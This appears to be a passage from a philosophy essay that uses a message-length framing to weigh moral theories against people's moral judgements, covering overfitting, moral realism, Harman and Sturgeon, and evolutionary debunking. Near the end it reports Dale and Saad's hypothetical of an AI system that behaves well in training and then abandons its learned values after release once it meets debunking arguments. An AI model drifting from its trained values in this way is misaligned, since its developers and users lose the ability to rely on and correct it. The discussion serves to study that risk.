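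### Exceptions added to match every verdict

In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers criticises the habit of revising a moral principle whenever it implies something unwelcome. Kant held that we must treat every person as an end and never merely as a means, yet he also accepted that husbands are superior to their wives. Powers sees the second view as an extra parameter that makes the principle fit the opinions of Kant's time. The resulting model also implies that inequality between men and women in pay and public life is acceptable.

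Powers finds a similar risk in the literature on trolley problems. In one case by the philosopher Frances Kamm, a trolley and a tractor are both heading for the same five people. Turning the trolley will make it hit one other person, whose body will stop the tractor. A philosopher whose principle gives a bad result here could add a clause for such cases. Powers thinks it might be better to leave the case out, and recommends fitting principles mainly to cases that can be generated by a simple rule such as "someone can harm one person to save many".

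Powers assumes that some of our judgements are false and that we can't reliably tell which. But the false judgements in the Kant example were widely shared. If nearly everyone around Kant accepted unequal marriage, a clause about husbands would have correctly predicted what the next person would say, so a code for their labels should include it. The clause is a mistake about morality, but it isn't overfitting in the statistical sense of fitting accidents of a sample that won't recur.

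Scientists often detect overfitting by testing a model on data they held back, as Agrawal and colleagues did with the Moral Machine choices. With moral labels, this test shows whether a clause predicts how people label cases, not whether the clause is right. Powers points out that a forecaster can look at the sky, but nobody can look up whether the trolley should turn. Powers also gives simplicity a smaller role than Hanson does, using it only to choose between models that are otherwise equally good. On that view, T's shortness alone wouldn't justify overriding the labels it mismatches.

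### Does the method presuppose moral realism?

Zhao, in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, asks why anyone should give up a moral judgement because it conflicts with a simple theory. His answer depends on moral realism, which he defines broadly as the view that there are moral truths, whether or not they depend on human attitudes. Anti-realists deny this. Among them, error theorists hold that all moral claims are untrue, and non-cognitivists hold that moral claims express attitudes such as disapproval instead of describing facts.

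A realist can argue that a simple theory is more likely to be true. Zhao compares this argument to that of a teacher who concludes from two identical essays that the students worked together, because students working independently would almost never write the same essay. In ethics, the facts to explain might be that it is wrong to injure people, to break promises and to fail to return a kindness. If each of n possible duties may or may not be real, there are 2^n possible sets of moral facts. If instead a single feature makes every wrong act wrong, and there are m candidates for that feature, there are only m possible sets.

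With ten possible duties and ten candidate features, the actual set of duties has a probability of 1 in 1,024 on the first view and 1 in 10 on the second. Stating the set takes 10 bits on the first view and 3.3 bits on the second, which favours the unified theory by about 100 to 1. MacKay applied the same reasoning to the number sequence. However, this reasoning assumes that every combination of duties was equally likely to begin with. A pluralist like Ross, who thought the basic duties self-evident, would deny that.

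Whether realists should favour simple theories depends on how simple they expect the moral truth to be and how far they trust their intuitions, and Zhao doesn't claim that all of them should. Ross trusted his intuitions and kept close to common opinion, while the philosopher Michael Huemer, also a realist, thinks many intuitions are unreliable and is willing to overturn them.

Anti-realists can't appeal to truth in this way, so Zhao considers other reasons they might value simplicity. One is convenience, but most people judge everyday cases effortlessly, while applying utilitarianism can require long calculations. Another is fairness. Shelly Kagan rejects moral distinctions that no deeper distinction explains, including, he thinks, the one between doing and allowing harm. Zhao replies that most of us accept some such distinctions even on reflection, and that every theory, including Kagan's,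 has to leave some distinction unexplained. An anti-realist might also just like tidy theories, but Zhao thinks it would be wrongly self-assertive to use a personal taste that other people don't share to condemn them for refusing to kill one person to save five.

Quasi-realists, who are non-cognitivists but still want to speak of moral truth, might restate the probability argument in terms of how confident people are in moral claims. Zhao doubts that this works, because the strength of someone's disapproval already represents how seriously wrong an act seems to them, and so can't also represent their confidence. One proposed solution is to measure confidence by how little ambivalence someone feels. Zhao replies that nobody has shown why ambivalence should obey Bayes' theorem.

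If Zhao is right, a realist and an anti-realist could agree on every code length and still disagree about whether to overrule the labels. They can measure the code lengths without taking a view on realism, because the labels are facts about what people said. An anti-realist can also have a reason to overrule some labels. Participants in the kidney experiments sometimes departed from their own usual choice, and a simple model of one person's choices can predict that usual choice better than a single answer does. An anti-realist who wants to act on settled attitudes should then follow the model over the unusual answer, without supposing that either is morally true.

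This reply also covers the effects of wording, which most people disown when someone points them out. Zhao accepts modest revisions of this kind. But many people still condemn the surgeon after reflection, so their condemnation belongs to their settled attitudes. The choice between T and P matters most in the surgeon case, and there an anti-realist can't use T's brevity as a reason to overrule the condemnation.

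### Do moral facts explain moral judgements?

Even a realist needs some reason to think the labels are connected to the moral facts. Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, describes someone who sees young hoodlums pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. The observer doesn't have to work out that this is wrong, but Harman asks whether the reaction is due to the actual wrongness of the act or only to a moral "sense" that the observer may have acquired through upbringing.

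He compares this with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and concludes that a proton has passed through. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), a set of course notes, Harman holds that the best explanation of the physicist's observation includes the proton, but that the moral observation is best explained by the observer's belief that cruelty to animals is wrong, whether or not that belief is true.

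Harman's argument can be restated in terms of message length. Suppose P contains a clause saying that people believe cruelty is wrong. If Alice adds that cruelty really is wrong, her message gets longer and Bob predicts the same labels. The same applies when T gives the shorter code. Bob can read "an act is wrong if an alternative would produce more welfare" as a moral truth or as a description of what people believe, and he decodes every label correctly either way. P can therefore contain the whole of T as something people believe. Protons, by contrast, also help to predict what other instruments will show, and without them Alice would need another explanation for why those instruments agree.

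The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon disagreed with Harman, arguing that moral facts do explain things, including why people act as they do (Pomona College, *Ethical Theory Spring 2021*, 2021). He asks what would have happened if the act had not been wrong. For burning the cat not to be wrong, something else about the situation would have to be different. The hoodlums might, for instance, have been doing something harmless, and then the observer would not have judged them to be doing wrong. The judgement therefore depends on the wrongness, much as the physicist's observation depends on the proton.

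Sturgeon's reply suits naturalist realism, the view that moral facts are a kind of natural fact. If an act's wrongness consists in something like the suffering it causes, Alice doesn't need an extra clause for it, since the world model, W, already includes suffering. A moral term might even shorten her message. If an institution's injustice helps predict who will rebel against it and who will condemn it, she can define injustice once and use it for both predictions.

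But the saving would be the same whatever she called the pattern. If T gives the shorter code, the labels follow differences in total welfare. A naturalist who identifies wrongness with failing to maximise welfare can then conclude that people are fairly good at detecting wrongness, while one who identifies it with violating rights would conclude from the same code lengths that people are detecting something else. Sturgeon can explain how moral facts could affect the labels, but choosing between these identifications takes an ethical argument, because the labels don't show which facts are the moral ones.

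### Moral facts that cause nothing

Non-naturalists hold that moral facts are not natural facts, and many think that moral facts have no effects. On that view, nobody labels an act "wrong" because it is wrong. If T gave the shorter code, that would show that the labels follow T, but they would also follow T if people shared it as a norm for reasons unrelated to its truth. The truth of T and a shared norm give every label the same probability as explanations, so more labels can't distinguish between them.

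People's convergence on T could still be some evidence that it is true. Suppose people were four times as likely to end up sharing T if it was true as if it was false. Their agreement would then be two bits of evidence for T, and more labels from people with the same norm wouldn't add any. But the figure of four has to come from somewhere other than the labels, and a non-naturalist who denies that moral facts have effects needs another explanation of why truth would make convergence more likely.

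Makin (2012), in *The Method of Moral Hypothesis*, thinks it is a mistake to treat intuitions as evidence. Paw prints and an overturned bin are evidence that a raccoon is in the house, but they aren't the reason it is there. By contrast, the fact that a story about Jones would hurt her feelings can be the reason telling it would be wrong. Makin says we ask "How do you know?" when we doubt a claim about raccoons, but "Why?" when we doubt a moral claim.

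Makin argues that if we treat intuitions as evidence, we have to explain how moral facts produced them, and that a sceptic will always win that argument because moral facts can't have produced them. On this view, no code length could justify the surgeon's act, and a defender of T would have to give a reason, such as that five deaths are worse than one. But this may separate evidence from reasons too sharply, since someone who learns that every friend they trust condemns a plan has some reason to think again, even before hearing why.

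### Evolution and the third factor

Evolutionary debunking arguments use the origin of our moral beliefs to challenge their justification. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate this with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have made you believe it even if it were false.

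In a debunking argument, natural selection takes the place of the pill. Sharon Street argues that selection strongly shaped our values and that there is no reason to think knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce. If moral truths don't depend on our attitudes, our values would then be very unlikely to match them. For a non-naturalist, this argument makes the earlier problem worse, because it explains the labels in detail without appealing to moral truth.

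Some realists answer that a third factor explains why moral beliefs and moral truths agree, although neither causes the other. In David Enoch's version, selection favoured creatures that valued survival and what promotes it. If survival is at least somewhat good, those creatures' values tended to be roughly right.

Critics object that selection would have made us believe survival is good whether or not it is, so Enoch assumes part of what is in doubt. Defenders can reply that we also have to use our eyes to check whether our eyesight is reliable. Even if Enoch is right, his answer doesn't help us choose between T and a theory with a duty not to kill, because both treat survival as good and disagree only about what we may do to secure it.

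Other debunking arguments have narrower targets. Dale and Saad mention Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial benevolence, and Joshua Greene, who argues that deontological values are less justified than consequentialist ones. An argument like Greene's could give Alice an independent reason, which the labels can't provide, to put the clause about killing in B. But it would have to show that concern for welfare has a better origin, and concern for the welfare of one's children and allies has an obvious evolutionary explanation too. T's demand for equal concern for everyone is harder to explain this way, so it may be the part of T that best survives debunking. It may also be the part that the labels support least, because equal values predicted the Moral Machine choices poorly.

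Dale and Saad are mainly interested in what these arguments mean for AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems appropriate values. They distinguish psychological targets, such as human preferences, from normative targets, such as maximising utility. P would suit the first kind and T the second. Choosing a psychological target doesn't avoid debunking arguments, because people may want a system to consider where their values came from. Even an unsound argument can matter, since a capable system might change its values in response to it.

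Dale and Saad describe several ways this could go wrong. A system that first meets debunking arguments after its release may behave well in training and then abandon the values it learned there. Developers could remove the arguments from its training data, but a capable system could reconstruct them from premises scattered through ordinary text. If developers instead train the system to accept a few good debunking arguments, such as one against favouring our own species, it might apply the same reasoning to the belief that friends and family matter. Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary" approach to alignment, drawn from work on moral uncertainty, that gives several moral views a share of influence over decisions.

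A system that stored T as the truth and B as a list of human errors would face a similar risk. If it learned to discard clauses that have an evolutionary explanation, it might discard the clause about killing first and then its concern for welfare.

### If the psychology wins

Suppose instead that a 400-bit moral grammar with no comparison of total welfare gives the shortest description of the labels. That would be strong evidence that people don't judge by T, but it wouldn't refute T, because people could be badly biased.

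The same is true of factual questions. Beckstead describes a study in which people answered questions with ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained the right answer. The right answer fell outside the range about 46 per cent of the time. A model of overconfidence predicts such ranges better than a theory on which people are as accurate as they claim, but nobody would revise their estimate of Everest's height as a result. Similarly, if a society that accepted slavery had supplied the moral labels, the shortest description of them would probably include a clause about whose interests count, but that wouldn't be a good argument for slavery.

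A win for P would still weaken the case for T. Some people accept T because it seems to be the principle behind most of their judgements, and they would lose that reason. Others would have to explain why so many labels are wrong without simply calling every mismatch a bias, since any theory can be defended that way.

The result matters more if moral truth depends on human attitudes. Suppose an act is wrong if people would condemn it after full and careful reflection. Labels given after such reflection would then be close to the moral facts, and T would be false if people still condemned the surgeon. Labels given quickly would count for less. Beckstead points out that on views like this, people in the past may have made fewer moral errors than we think, which he considers a disadvantage of such views. For an error theorist, every "wrong" label is untrue whichever description is shorter, while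 a non-cognitivist would learn only which attitudes people have.

A detailed P could also support a debunking argument. If its clauses showed that much of our condemnation depends on things like the order of the questions, those labels would no longer be evidence for any moral theory, including theories that fit them better than T does.
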